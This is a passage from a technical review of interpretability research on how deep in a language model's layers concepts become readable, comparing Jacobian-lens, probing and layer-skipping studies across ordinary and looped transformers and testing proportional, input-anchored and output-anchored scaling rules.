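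To find the boundaries, they first compared the lens's word directions at every pair of layers. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers have the same pattern of similarities among words. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. Four other statistics changed at about the same depths:

- The lens's top words almost never matched the model's next word in the early layers, matched it a little more often from the start of the middle range, and matched it much more often in the last few layers.
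- The scores for different words looked like random noise in the first third. After that, a few words stood out from the rest.
- In the middle layers, the lens's top word tended to stay the same from one text position to the next. Near the input and the output, it changed from token to token.
- The word directions occupied only a small share of the available dimensions in the early layers, then spread out over most of them.

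The boundaries at 38% and 92% are approximate. Neighbouring samples are about four percentage points apart, so the first boundary could lie between 33% and 38%, and the second between 92% and 96%. Gurnee and colleagues note that the sparse sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. They also chose the upper boundary after looking at the results, and had not defined beforehand what separates an intermediate concept from preparation for the output. The next word sometimes appears in the middle range too.

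A more serious problem is that all these measurements depend on the lens. The comparison between layers and the count of dimensions use only the lens's directions, not the vectors the model computes for any particular text. Both could therefore change at 38% because the model changes there or because the lens starts to work there. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right for the early layers.

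They ran one experiment that doesn't need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of two countries' token vectors, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. They varied the mixture from all of one country to all of the other and measured where the residual vector lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly along the line as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed near one end as the mixture changed, then jumped to the other.

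This is good evidence that something in Sonnet 4.5 changes at about that depth. But the experiment measures how the model resolves an ambiguous word, and a model might do that at a different layer from the one where it works out, say, that a reviewer is angry. The lens also showed the names of the unmixed countries after only a few layers, so it can pick up some information in the first third of the network, at least about the word the model has just received.

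The researchers repeated key experiments on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Exchanging lens directions could change the model's answer at all three sizes. The researchers still list the effect of model size on the workspace as an open question. The 38% and 92% boundaries come from Sonnet 4.5 alone, so they can't distinguish the three rules.

### Other models with ordinary layers

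Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. They approximated each residual vector by a combination of up to 25 word directions and counted the words with substantial weight. For a question about what the largest land animal eats, they separated words in the conversation from related words that were never used in it, such as "food". They found none of these related words below layer 20 and counted 42 occurrences between layers 24 and 48.

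Wang and Reid treat layers 24 to 48 as the model's working band and intervene there, but they measured the first content earlier, at layers 20 to 23. Layer 24 is 37.5% of the way through the model, almost exactly where Sonnet's 38% would fall. The interventions changed the model's answers, so the band must include layers that affect those answers, but this doesn't show where the band starts or ends.

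The measured onset also depends on a threshold. Without a minimum weight, the procedure selects some words at every depth, because it always picks the best available combination. In a simpler count of the lens's top eight words, with no minimum weight, the unspoken words were also nearly absent below layer 20, appearing only six times. The later boundary is less certain. On the animal question, unspoken words persisted into the top layers. When a prompt asked the model to describe a sport without naming it, sport concepts appeared 123 times in the working band but disappeared from the last eight layers.

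The onset is 31 to 36% of the way through Qwen and 33 to 38% of the way through Sonnet, which is consistent with the proportional rule. However, Gurnee and colleagues report Sonnet's depths as percentages rather than layer counts. If Sonnet has between about 61 and 70 layers, its onset could also be the same number of layers from the input as Qwen's, and the same number from the output.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, followed up on Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They intervened in the middle half of each model, layers 16 to 48 of 64. This band is purely a convention, and successful interventions within it couldn't show where a boundary lies either.

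In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied two open-weight models of different depths: GPT-OSS-20B, with 24 layers, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 40. Each model had to reason about its next move through a maze drawn as a grid of characters. The researchers listed several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and "horizontal", and added up the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gave them at each layer. They call the logarithm of this sum "loudness". In both models, loudness was high across a broad range of middle layers and fell sharply near the output, as we would expect from the Sonnet results.

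Loudness peaked at layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and at layer 27 in Qwen. Counting layers from 0, as they do, we can use the first peak to predict the second:

| Rule | Predicted peak in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|
| Input-anchored | 15 |
| Proportional | 25 |
| Output-anchored | 31 |

The observed peak is closest to the proportional prediction. But Dimofte and colleagues fitted the lens at only nine of Qwen's layers (every fourth layer from 3 to 35), so the true peak could easily be a layer or two away from 27. The proportional and output-anchored predictions are only six layers apart.

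They also trained probes at nearly every layer to predict the model's next move. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, and the best layer was 17. In Qwen, the best layer was 27, but linear probes did just as well at layer 19. Because the curves are so flat, the exact peaks are weak evidence about the scaling rule. The input-anchored rule still fits worst, since it requires Qwen's later peak in loudness to be an error of about twelve layers.

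Probes did better at the text positions with the highest loudness than at random ones, whichever layer they used. But when Dimofte and colleagues took whichever of the four moves the lens ranked highest as its prediction, it was right only 27% of the time at layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 25% for guessing. The lens could be used to detect that the model was processing directions, but not to predict which one it would choose.

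### Models that reuse their layers

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. This separates two things that always go together in an ordinary transformer: how much computation the model has done, and how close it is to a point where training requires its state to be readable as words. Wang and Reid compared two looped models with Qwen3.6-27B:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
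|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with their own weights | 64 | 48 | 8 |
| Order in which they run | Each once | All 48, four times | 2 once, 4 sixteen times, 2 once |
| Total layer steps | 64 | 192 | 68 |
| State that training reads as words | After the last layer | After every loop | After the final two layers |

They treated each run of a layer as a separate layer, so layer 10 of Ouro's second loop is step 58 of 192, counting from 0. They then fitted the lens as usual, with 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

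When the lens's target was Ouro's final state, it showed little but punctuation throughout the first three loops. A researcher using only that lens would have concluded that concepts first appear in the last quarter of the model. When each layer's target was the end of its own loop, the lens showed meaningful content much earlier. Wang and Reid gave the model a riddle that begins "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The lens showed "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop, and "Italy" from the second loop through the fourth.

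Ouro therefore has four bands, one in each loop, and Wang and Reid place each at layers 24 to 40 of the 48. Over the whole 192-step computation, the bands begin at about 13%, 38%, 63% and 88% of the depth, so no single depth fraction describes all four. The bands aren't sharply separate. In the fourth loop, the lens produced an average of 22.3 words per layer inside the band and 16.6 outside it. In the later loops, the contrast is visible only in per-layer averages, because nearly twice as many layers are outside the band as inside. These averages support the claim that layers 24 to 40 are richer in content, but not that the content starts precisely at layer 24.

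The logit lens gave the model's next word 64 to 71% of the time at the ends of loops, but only 1 to 7% of the time in the middle. Each loop seems to convert its results into something close to words, which the next loop converts back into another form.

Huginn behaves differently. Wang and Reid gave it the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and applied four lenses with different targets to the same run of the model. The lens aimed at the end of the fourth repeat ranked "Tokyo" first in repeats 2 and 3, the one aimed at the eighth in repeat 7, the one aimed at the twelfth in repeats 10 and 11, and the one aimed at the model's exit in repeats 14 and 15. The apparent location of "Tokyo" therefore depended on the lens's target.

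With only these four lenses, Huginn's concepts seemed to accumulate steadily with depth, but this rise came from the uneven spacing of the targets. When Wang and Reid added twelve more lenses, so that every layer was within one repeat of a target, the trend flattened out. On the land-animal question, the count was 5 in the first group of four layers, between 31 and 44 across eleven groups in the middle, and 92 at the exit.

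Throughout the plateau, Huginn apparently rebuilds the answer "Tokyo" from the input at each repeat instead of computing it once and storing it. The model feeds an encoded copy of the input back in at every repeat. When Wang and Reid cut off this copy from the eighth repeat onwards, the typical rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repeat, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced the copy with one from a different question, the model answered the new question in all 30 trials, even if the swap came after twelve repeats.

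### Bands and trained readout points

These results suggest that a band forms relative to a point where training makes the state readable as words, wherever that point falls in the total depth. Ouro has four such points and a band before each of them. Huginn is trained to produce words only from its exit state, and its count jumps only there. Training also varied Huginn's number of repeats, so the same final layers had to work with states from many depths. That may explain why its middle layers are all weakly readable. The logit lens gave the model's next word 15 to 25% of the time throughout the repeated layers, compared with at most 9% in the middle layers of Qwen.

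The lens matrices also depend on the distance to the target. In Ouro, matrices at equal distances from the ends of their own loops had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 at unequal distances. In Huginn, two separately fitted sets of matrices had a similarity of 0.9991 at equal distances, but shifting one set by a single repeat reduced this to 0.43. When the target was always Ouro's final output, the matrices for two runs of the same layer were no more alike than any other pair. A layer's average contribution to the final output depends more on when it runs than on which weights it uses.

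There are several reasons not to extend this directly to ordinary transformers. Every loop in Ouro has 48 layers, so a band that starts at layer 24 is always 24 layers from the start of the loop, a fixed distance from its end, and halfway through. The experiment rules out a single position in the whole computation, but it doesn't show whether the band in a longer loop would keep its distance from the start, keep its distance from the end, or stretch. Ouro and Huginn also differ in size, training, and how they feed in the input. Wang and Reid say that separating these influences would require training models that differ only in what happens between iterations.

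Their interventions do show that the loops matter for changing a concept as well as for reading it. They took questions whose answer depends on a concept, such as a country, and swapped that concept's direction for another's. The answer changed accordingly in 42% of trials in Qwen. In Ouro it changed in 38% when they made the swap in the second, third and fourth loops, but in only 21% when they made it in the second loop alone. In the trials that failed, the new answer often ranked near the top by the end of the second loop, but the later loops restored the original.

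Deleting a concept's direction in Ouro's second loop left all 42 initially correct answers correct, but deleting the ten word directions that best described each vector left only 6 correct. The later loops can make up for a small deletion, but not a large one. In Huginn, by contrast, an exchange near the final target worked as well as one that also covered the earlier targets, though it succeeded in only 13% of trials. Anyone steering a looped model therefore has to choose which repeats to change as well as which layers.

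### How far the lens can reach

The main objection to the 38% boundary in Sonnet is that the Jacobian lens weakens with distance from its target. Concepts may be present in the first third of the model but too far from the end for the lens to detect.

The averaging makes this likely. Different prompts give similar derivatives close to the target, but over tens of layers the derivatives depend on the prompt, so most of them cancel in the average, like the effect on "river" in the earlier example. Wang and Reid measured the size of the averaged matrix on a scale where the identity matrix has size 1. In Ouro it was 1.24 one layer before the target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 at distances greater than one loop. Yan and colleagues found a similar trend in Qwen3-8B, where both the lens's errors were larger in layers further from the target. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to these errors.

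If the lens could read only a fixed number of layers back from the output, the output-anchored rule would appear true even if it were false. Suppose the limit is 40 layers and the concepts we want are present from the start. Because of this limit, they would seem to begin at layer 24 of a 64-layer model (38% of the way through) and at layer 86 of a 126-layer model (68%).

Wang and Reid reply that the lens can still carry a specific concept after it has lost most of the rest of the vector. They tested this with "Italy" in the boot riddle. They took a state that they knew contained the concept, used the fitted matrix to carry it to a later point that they also knew contained it, and checked whether "Italy" was still recoverable. They also measured the cosine similarity between the carried state and the one the model actually computed there:

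| Route | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity | "Italy" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, band to final layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, band to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, second loop's band to third loop's band | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

In Qwen, the overall match was poor. At this distance the carried state gave the model's own top word only 2% of the time, but "Italy" remained. Across Ouro's loop boundary the overall match was better, but the strength of "Italy" fell to about a tenth of what it was in the real state, and it no longer stood out from control words. Overall similarity is therefore a poor basis for trusting or dismissing a lens reading.

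Wang and Reid conclude that the boundary between loops destroys the concept's format, and that the next loop has to rebuild it. The intervention results fit this, but the "Italy" test alone can't quite establish it, because distance and the loop boundary change together in Ouro. Layer 24 is only 23 layers from the loop's last layer, so any route that starts in the band and stays within one loop is shorter than the shortest route across the boundary. The only successful route longer than 23 layers is in another model, and the lens's reach varies greatly between models. In Huginn, it is about two repeats, or eight layers. The whole comparison also rests on a single riddle.

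The matched-distance comparisons are stronger. In the first loop of Ouro, the lens returned only words about footwear at the layers where it returned "Italy" in the second loop. Those layers have the same weights and are equally far from the ends of their loops, so weaker transmission can't explain the difference. The same control turned Huginn's rising curve into a plateau. These comparisons show that some changes from one loop to the next happen in the model and others come from the lens.

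This reply is incomplete for the first third of Sonnet or Qwen. The "Italy" test shows that the lens can reach from the final layer of Qwen back to layer 24, but it doesn't test whether the lens could have found a concept at layer 10. Loops can't be compared at equal distances in an ordinary transformer, because it has no second loop. Moving the target closer is also difficult. The end of an Ouro loop is a good target because training has made the state there readable as words. The middle of an ordinary transformer has no such point, so a lens aimed at layer 24 would produce vectors that still need translating into words.

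The experiment with mixed country names avoids this problem in Sonnet, but readable concepts don't always come with sharp switching. Wang and Reid ran a version of the experiment and measured the fraction of the mixing range over which the response went from 10% to 90%. This fraction was 0.10 in Qwen, a sharp switch, but 0.55 in Ouro, where the lens also found usable concepts. After further training on reasoning, Ouro's figure fell to 0.20, while its response to the other interventions hardly changed.

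A probe can be trained directly on the early layers, without using the lens. In the 80-layer Llama model that Okamoto and Sarti studied, a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, 10% of the way through. That was a different model and a different kind of concept, but the result shows that information can be available well before 38% of depth. If the Jacobian lens finds nothing in the first third of a model, that is weak evidence that a monitor placed there would have nothing to detect.

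## Whether a deeper model stretches the computation of a shallower one

Probes and lenses track one concept at a time, but Csordás and colleagues compared whole layers. They tested how well each layer of a shallow model predicts each layer of a deeper one. If the deeper model does the same computation in smaller steps, layers at equal fractions of depth should match best, and many concepts should sit at roughly the same fraction of depth in both models.

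### Linear maps between two Qwen models

The two models came from the Qwen 2.5 series: the 1.5B model, with 28 layers, and the 14B model, with 48. They cut text into the same tokens, so their vectors can be paired token by token. For every pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map f from the shallower model's residual vector to the deeper model's, which took 1,344 maps and 80 GPU-days. They scored each map by its relative error:

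error = ‖h_deep − f(h_shallow)‖ / ‖h_deep‖

Prediction errors were lowest between layers at the same fraction of depth in the 1.5B and 14B models. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the errors did not divide the 14B model's 48 layers into about 28 that were predictable and 20 that were not. That split should appear if the 14B model used its 20 extra layers for work that the 1.5B model never does, because the results of that work should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

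In the middle of the stack, the diagonal clearly favours the proportional rule, which matches layer 14 of the smaller model to layer 24 of the larger one. The input-anchored rule would match that layer to layer 14 of the larger model, and the output-anchored rule would match it to layer 34. The diagonal does little to distinguish the proportional rule from the mixed rule, though, because with four layers fixed at each end, their predictions for these two models never differ by more than three layers.

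The maps are also better evidence about which layers correspond than about whether the deeper model does anything new. The error depends mostly on the vector's largest components, so a new feature that adds little to the vector's length would barely change the error, even if it determined the model's answer. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than depth (the 14B model has 40 attention heads per layer, compared with 12 in the shallower model). Csordás and colleagues say the result needs checking on other models, including deeper ones.

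*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for small transformers trained on artificial languages. A tree of rules generates each sentence. Two languages share the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but have different lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and grammar. The best possible predictor works up the tree from the words seen so far and then down to the next word, which takes seven steps in a tree with four levels.

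In 8-layer transformers, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers, as the theory predicts. In deeper models, this profile stretched over the whole depth. A deeper model could instead have finished in seven layers and carried the answer unchanged to the output, so ordinary training can produce stretching even when the extra layers aren't needed. This doesn't show that large models behave the same way, because processing natural language has no known number of steps.

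### A change near the midpoint

Csordás and colleagues also looked within single models for depths where the computation changes. When they ran ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset through the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, several measurements changed at about the same depth, near the middle.

The first measure was the size of each layer's contribution divided by the length of the residual vector it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The ratio should decline somewhat even in an untrained model, because the residual vector grows as layers add to it, but that decline would be gradual.

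They then measured the cosine between each contribution and the residual vector. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine suggests that it erases existing features, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens them. The cosine was mostly positive near the input, largely negative for the rest of the first half, and then switched to positive around the middle. This reading is rough, because the cosine is also negative when a layer erases one feature and writes another, so the new feature goes undetected.

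To test for causal effects, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, but skipping them changed the model's current prediction about as much as skipping earlier layers did. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, predictions at later tokens barely changed if the layer was in the second half, apart from a few layers near the top. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final output near the midpoint. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction and computes little that later tokens use.

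In any transformer, a layer's effect on later tokens has to fall towards the last layer. In an 80-layer model, what layer 60 writes at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention in layers 61 to 80, and what layer 80 writes can't reach them at all. That would explain a steady decline, but not a sharp drop halfway through the layers.

The change was also near the middle in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which have 32 and 126 layers. If we place it at layer 16 of the smallest model, the input-anchored rule predicts layer 16 in all three. The output-anchored rule predicts layers 64 and 110 in the two larger models, and the proportional rule predicts layers 40 and 63. These predictions are far enough apart that we can choose between them with a midpoint judged by eye.

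The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. The 8B and 14B versions resembled Llama, although their later layers contributed more. In the 32B version, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model began combining information from earlier tokens only at about layer 40.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on the change of sign. They tested twelve Qwen 2.5 models on three sets of questions and recorded the layer at which the average cosine turned from negative to positive. We can average their results for each depth and use the 28-layer models to predict the others (layers count from 0):

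| | 48-layer models | 64-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 29 | 44 |
| Input-anchored prediction | 17 | 17 |
| Proportional prediction | 29 | 39 |
| Output-anchored prediction | 37 | 53 |

The proportional rule is the most accurate at both depths, although it places the change five layers too early in the 64-layer models. Individual results vary a good deal, and among the 28-layer models the change came anywhere from layer 11 to layer 20.

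In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of test to 26 protein models from seven families, many of which fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next one. Skipping late layers again had little effect on later computation, and in most families the pattern was clearer in larger models. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the least effect were mainly the earliest. A weak second half is evidently common in transformers, but training can produce other arrangements.

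### Smaller steps that still depend on one another

If deeper models only take smaller steps, one might expect each layer to make a minor correction that hardly depends on its neighbours. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested for such dependence. Write g_i(h) for what layer i adds to a vector h. For two adjacent layers i and j, they compared what layer j adds with and without layer i's contribution in its input:

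joint part = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is zero if layer j would have added the same thing anyway. For longer runs of layers, they subtracted everything that smaller subsets could explain, leaving only what requires every layer in the run.

In seven models with 16 to 32 layers, the joint part for pairs grew during training from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80 times the size of layer j's own contribution. Joint parts for three to six layers grew much more. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the joint part of runs of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while deleting a random vector of the same length doubled it. Deleting the joint part did more damage than deleting the random vector in every model and at every run length.

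For pairs, the joint part was smaller in deeper Pythia models, falling from 0.69 with 16 layers to about 0.6 with 24 and about 0.55 with 32. This is weak evidence for smaller steps, because deeper models already had smaller joint parts before training, and training increased them by a similar factor at every depth. For runs of six layers, there was no clear trend with depth.

In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the dependence was concentrated in a band of layers in the first half. Removing layers 18 to 21 raised perplexity from 35 to 156, but removing layers 5 to 8 raised it to about 16,000. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate the loss of almost any single middle layer, but that evidently doesn't extend to four in a row. A stretched computation may therefore still consist of steps that build on each other, at least in the first half.

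### Four stages, and whether their lengths are fixed

In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages:

- In detokenization, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous few tokens.
- In feature engineering, the model builds up features of the text. Probe accuracy rises, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word.
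- In prediction ensembling, from about the midpoint, many components jointly turn those features into candidate next words. "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular words, become common and are most numerous about 85% of the way through.
- In residual sharpening, the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence. "Suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular words, outnumber prediction neurons.

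They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, and several stages can overlap. The boundary between the second and third stages is close to the midpoint that Csordás and colleagues found. If the first and last stages took the same number of layers in deeper models while the middle stages took more, that would support the mixed rule.

For detokenization, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide the layer counts. They took words that a model normally reads as one token, such as "table", and forced the model to read them in pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". Some splits worked, in that the vector at the last piece ended up close to the one for the whole word, and others failed. They copied the residual vector at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one, one layer at a time, and found the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. By that layer,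 the model has mostly assembled the word. For seven of their twelve models, the layer (counted from 0) was:

| Model | Layers in model | Word in two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
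| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The Pythia results are a very clear case of input-anchoring. Four-piece words take seven of the 16 layers in Pythia-1B, or 44% of its depth, which is deep enough for the rules to predict clearly different layers in a deeper model. The proportional rule would put the same step at layer 13 of the 32-layer model, but it was at layer 6. Width doesn't easily explain why the layer stays the same, because the 16-layer model is twice as wide as the 24-layer one.

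GPT-2 is also closer to the input-anchored rule. It shifts by at most two layers, while the proportional rule predicts three to five. OPT is the exception, as its layers moved by three each time, within about one layer of the proportional prediction.

Busigin and Pinter find that the number of layers this stage takes depends mainly on how a model represents the positions of tokens. Pythia and Llama 2 use rotary encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, and need few layers. GPT-2 and OPT learn a separate vector for each absolute position and need more, perhaps because they must first compute which token comes just before another. That explanation fits all twelve models, but nobody has tested it. It also doesn't explain why the stage takes more layers in deeper OPT models but not in deeper Pythia models. The experiments cover only words that the tokenizer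 could have kept whole, so names and rare words may take more layers.

Near the output, a point 85% of the way through leaves about two layers in a 12-layer model and seven in a 48-layer one. But the 85% figure is a rough summary of many models, and the suppression neurons are concentrated in the "final few layers", which could mean either a count or a share. Hu and colleagues give more usable numbers. They recorded the layer at which the logit lens's top five words first overlapped with the model's final top five by more than 0.3 on average. In all 36 combinations of model and question set, between one and five layers remained after that layer. The average was 3.0 layers in the 28-layer models, 2.3 in the 48-layer ones and 3.2 in the 64-layer ones. If the distance had grown in proportion to depth, the last two averages would have been 5.1 and 6.9.

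So in the same models and on the same questions, the change of sign stays at roughly the same share of depth, while agreement with the final words stays at the same distance from the output, as the mixed rule predicts. However, a late conversion into output coordinates would make the logit lens show a constant distance even if the model determined its answer earlier. The numbers therefore support a conversion stage of constant length better than they support the idea that the model determines its answer only a few layers before the end.

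### Whether harder questions use more layers

All three rules assume that a concept has one layer in a given model, which would be wrong if the model needed more layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues tested this on maths problems from the MATH dataset, which are graded by difficulty, and on questions from MQuAKE with a known number of reasoning steps. For 20 examples at each level, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much skipping it affected later tokens. The average didn't move to later layers as the problems became harder. Within individual arithmetic problems, the later steps of a calculation didn't use later layers than the first steps.

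Hu and colleagues compared everyday text completion (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and contest maths (AIME24), and also concluded that difficulty has no consistent effect. In the four instruction-tuned models, the cosine changed sign three to five layers later on grade-school maths than on text completion, but no later on contest maths than on grade-school maths. The shift may reflect the kind of text more than its difficulty.

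*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) argued that these tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. It used short family stories that take 2 to 10 steps to resolve, with 100 stories for each number of steps. In one two-step story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Every answer is a single token, such as "daughter", so the model has to do the whole computation before producing that token.

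At that final position, they applied the logit lens to pretrained models with 12 to 48 layers. From about two-thirds of the way through, the lens gave most of its probability to words for family relations, though the exact depth varied between model families. Unlike the overlap measure above, this point is not at a fixed distance from the output, since two-thirds leaves 4 layers in the shallowest model and 16 in the deepest. The kind of answer may become readable at a similar share of depth across models, even if the exact ranking of words settles at a fixed distance from the output.

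In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer for stories of every length. In several of the largest, including Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The size of this delay is uncertain because these models did worse on long stories. When accuracy is plotted by layer, a lower curve reaches any given accuracy at a later layer, even if it starts rising at the same one.

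Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied vectors from the original run into the altered one to trace where the information went. In longer stories, information about the relation moved out of its token at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final token earlier, but this second effect disappeared in stories with a wider mix of relations. Harder questions may therefore cause some steps to start earlier, as well as causing the answer to appear later.

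Models adapted their use of depth most clearly when they were trained on the task. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, longer stories took more layers to solve, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language-modeling ability and did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Models given a lighter update, restricted to attention, kept their language ability and solved stories of every length at similar depths, although they spread the exchange of information between tokens over more layers for longer stories. Csordás and colleagues had earlier found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps of a calculation.

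The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Csordás, Hu and their colleagues measured how all the layers behave on average, and those averages hardly change as problems get harder. Curth and colleagues measured the layer at which one answer appears at one token, which can shift by several layers without changing the average much. The second kind of measurement matters more for locating a concept.

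We can add difficulty to the straight-line rules with one more term, where k is the number of reasoning steps a prompt requires:

p = a + bL + ck

If c is 0, each rule works as before. If c is half a layer per step, going from 2-step to 10-step prompts moves the concept by four layers. The input- and output-anchored rules' predictions also differ by four layers for models with 28 and 32 layers, so using different prompts for the two models could make the comparison favor the wrong rule. For models with 32 and 80 layers, the predictions differ by 48 layers, so a shift of four would hardly matter.

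Giving every model the same prompts solves this only if the researchers keep all the prompts in the analysis. Many studies analyse only the questions that a model answers correctly, and deeper models usually get more of the hard ones right. The average k of the questions kept would then be higher for deeper models. If c is positive, the concept would appear to move later as models get deeper, even if its position on each question stayed the same.

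## Probing for word meaning: whether features keep the same order in every model

Comparing whole layers shows how two models correspond, but monitoring one feature, such as emotional tone, requires knowing where that feature sits. Researchers who probe for grammar and word meaning have mostly asked the easier question of whether one kind of information becomes readable before another, and whether the order is the same in every model. The best-known answer comes from studies of BERT, an early Google transformer. BERT is an encoder, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Llama and most other current language models are decoders, which predict each word from the text before it.

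### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight tasks, from labelling parts of speech to working out which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). They used two methods to locate each task among BERT's layers. First, they gave a probe a weighted mix of all the layers, let it learn the weights, and used those weights to average the layer numbers. Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each extra layer raised the score.

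In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came first by both measures, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This order is the source of the claim that BERT handles syntax before semantics. But for many tasks, scores rose most in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess many easy cases.

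"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports that the tasks come in the same order in the 12-layer BERT-base as in the 24-layer BERT-large, each at roughly the same relative depth, and calls this a "stretching effect". This is early evidence for the proportional rule, but it covers only two depths, and some of the tasks can't test the rule. For two of the semantic tasks, the learned weights were nearly uniform, and uniform weights put the average layer in the middle of any model.

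The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They switched to "organization" (the team) only after identifying Toronto as what was "smoked", so a later step in the supposed pipeline came before an earlier one.

Later work has weakened the claim further. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for such a separation between layers and found it inconclusive. They found stronger regularities with their own probe, which also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and they doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain BERT. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested syntax probes on nonsense sentences with normal grammar and concluded that the probes had relied partly on word meaning.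 The layer where such a probe does best therefore isn't the location of syntax alone.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"). In English, linear probes read inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 or more at nearly every depth, so this feature isn't specific to early layers. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell in later layers. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, also found that word-level concepts became harder to separate in the later layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

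### Fifty-eight features in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) report the broadest test of a shared order in *Where meaning lives*. They probed five encoders with 24 layers each and five decoders with 24 to 64 layers. Most of their 58 features describe how people respond to words, including how pleasant they find a word (its valence), how concrete they find it, and how quickly they recognise it. Others, such as frequency, come from collections of text. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict each feature's value from a word's vector, drawing 4,000 words at a time from a pool of 9,966.

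A word has a different vector in every context, so they extracted it in three ways:

- In the isolated method, the model received the word alone.
- In the template method, it received "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- In the averaged method, it received 50 sentences containing the word, and they averaged the 50 vectors.

They scored probes by R², the share of the variation in a feature that the probe predicts for words outside its training set. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. They then shuffled the feature's values among the words, retrained the probe, and subtracted the new score:

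selectivity = R² with real values − R² with shuffled values

Finally, they calculated a centre of mass for each feature. With S for the selectivity at layer ℓ, L for the number of layers and S_min for the lowest selectivity at any layer:

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ/L)(S − S_min) / Σ (S − S_min)

Subtracting the lowest value removes the pull towards the middle that made Diera and Scherp's centres hard to interpret. If selectivity is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55 at layers 1 to 4, the plain weighted average is about 2.55, close to the midpoint of 2.5, but the corrected average is 3. The corrected average is also noisier, because when a curve is nearly flat, small random differences between layers determine where its centre falls.

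With averaged vectors, frequency and other lexical properties came early. Valence, concreteness, and other emotional, experiential and social features came later. The last layer was not the best for any feature in any model.

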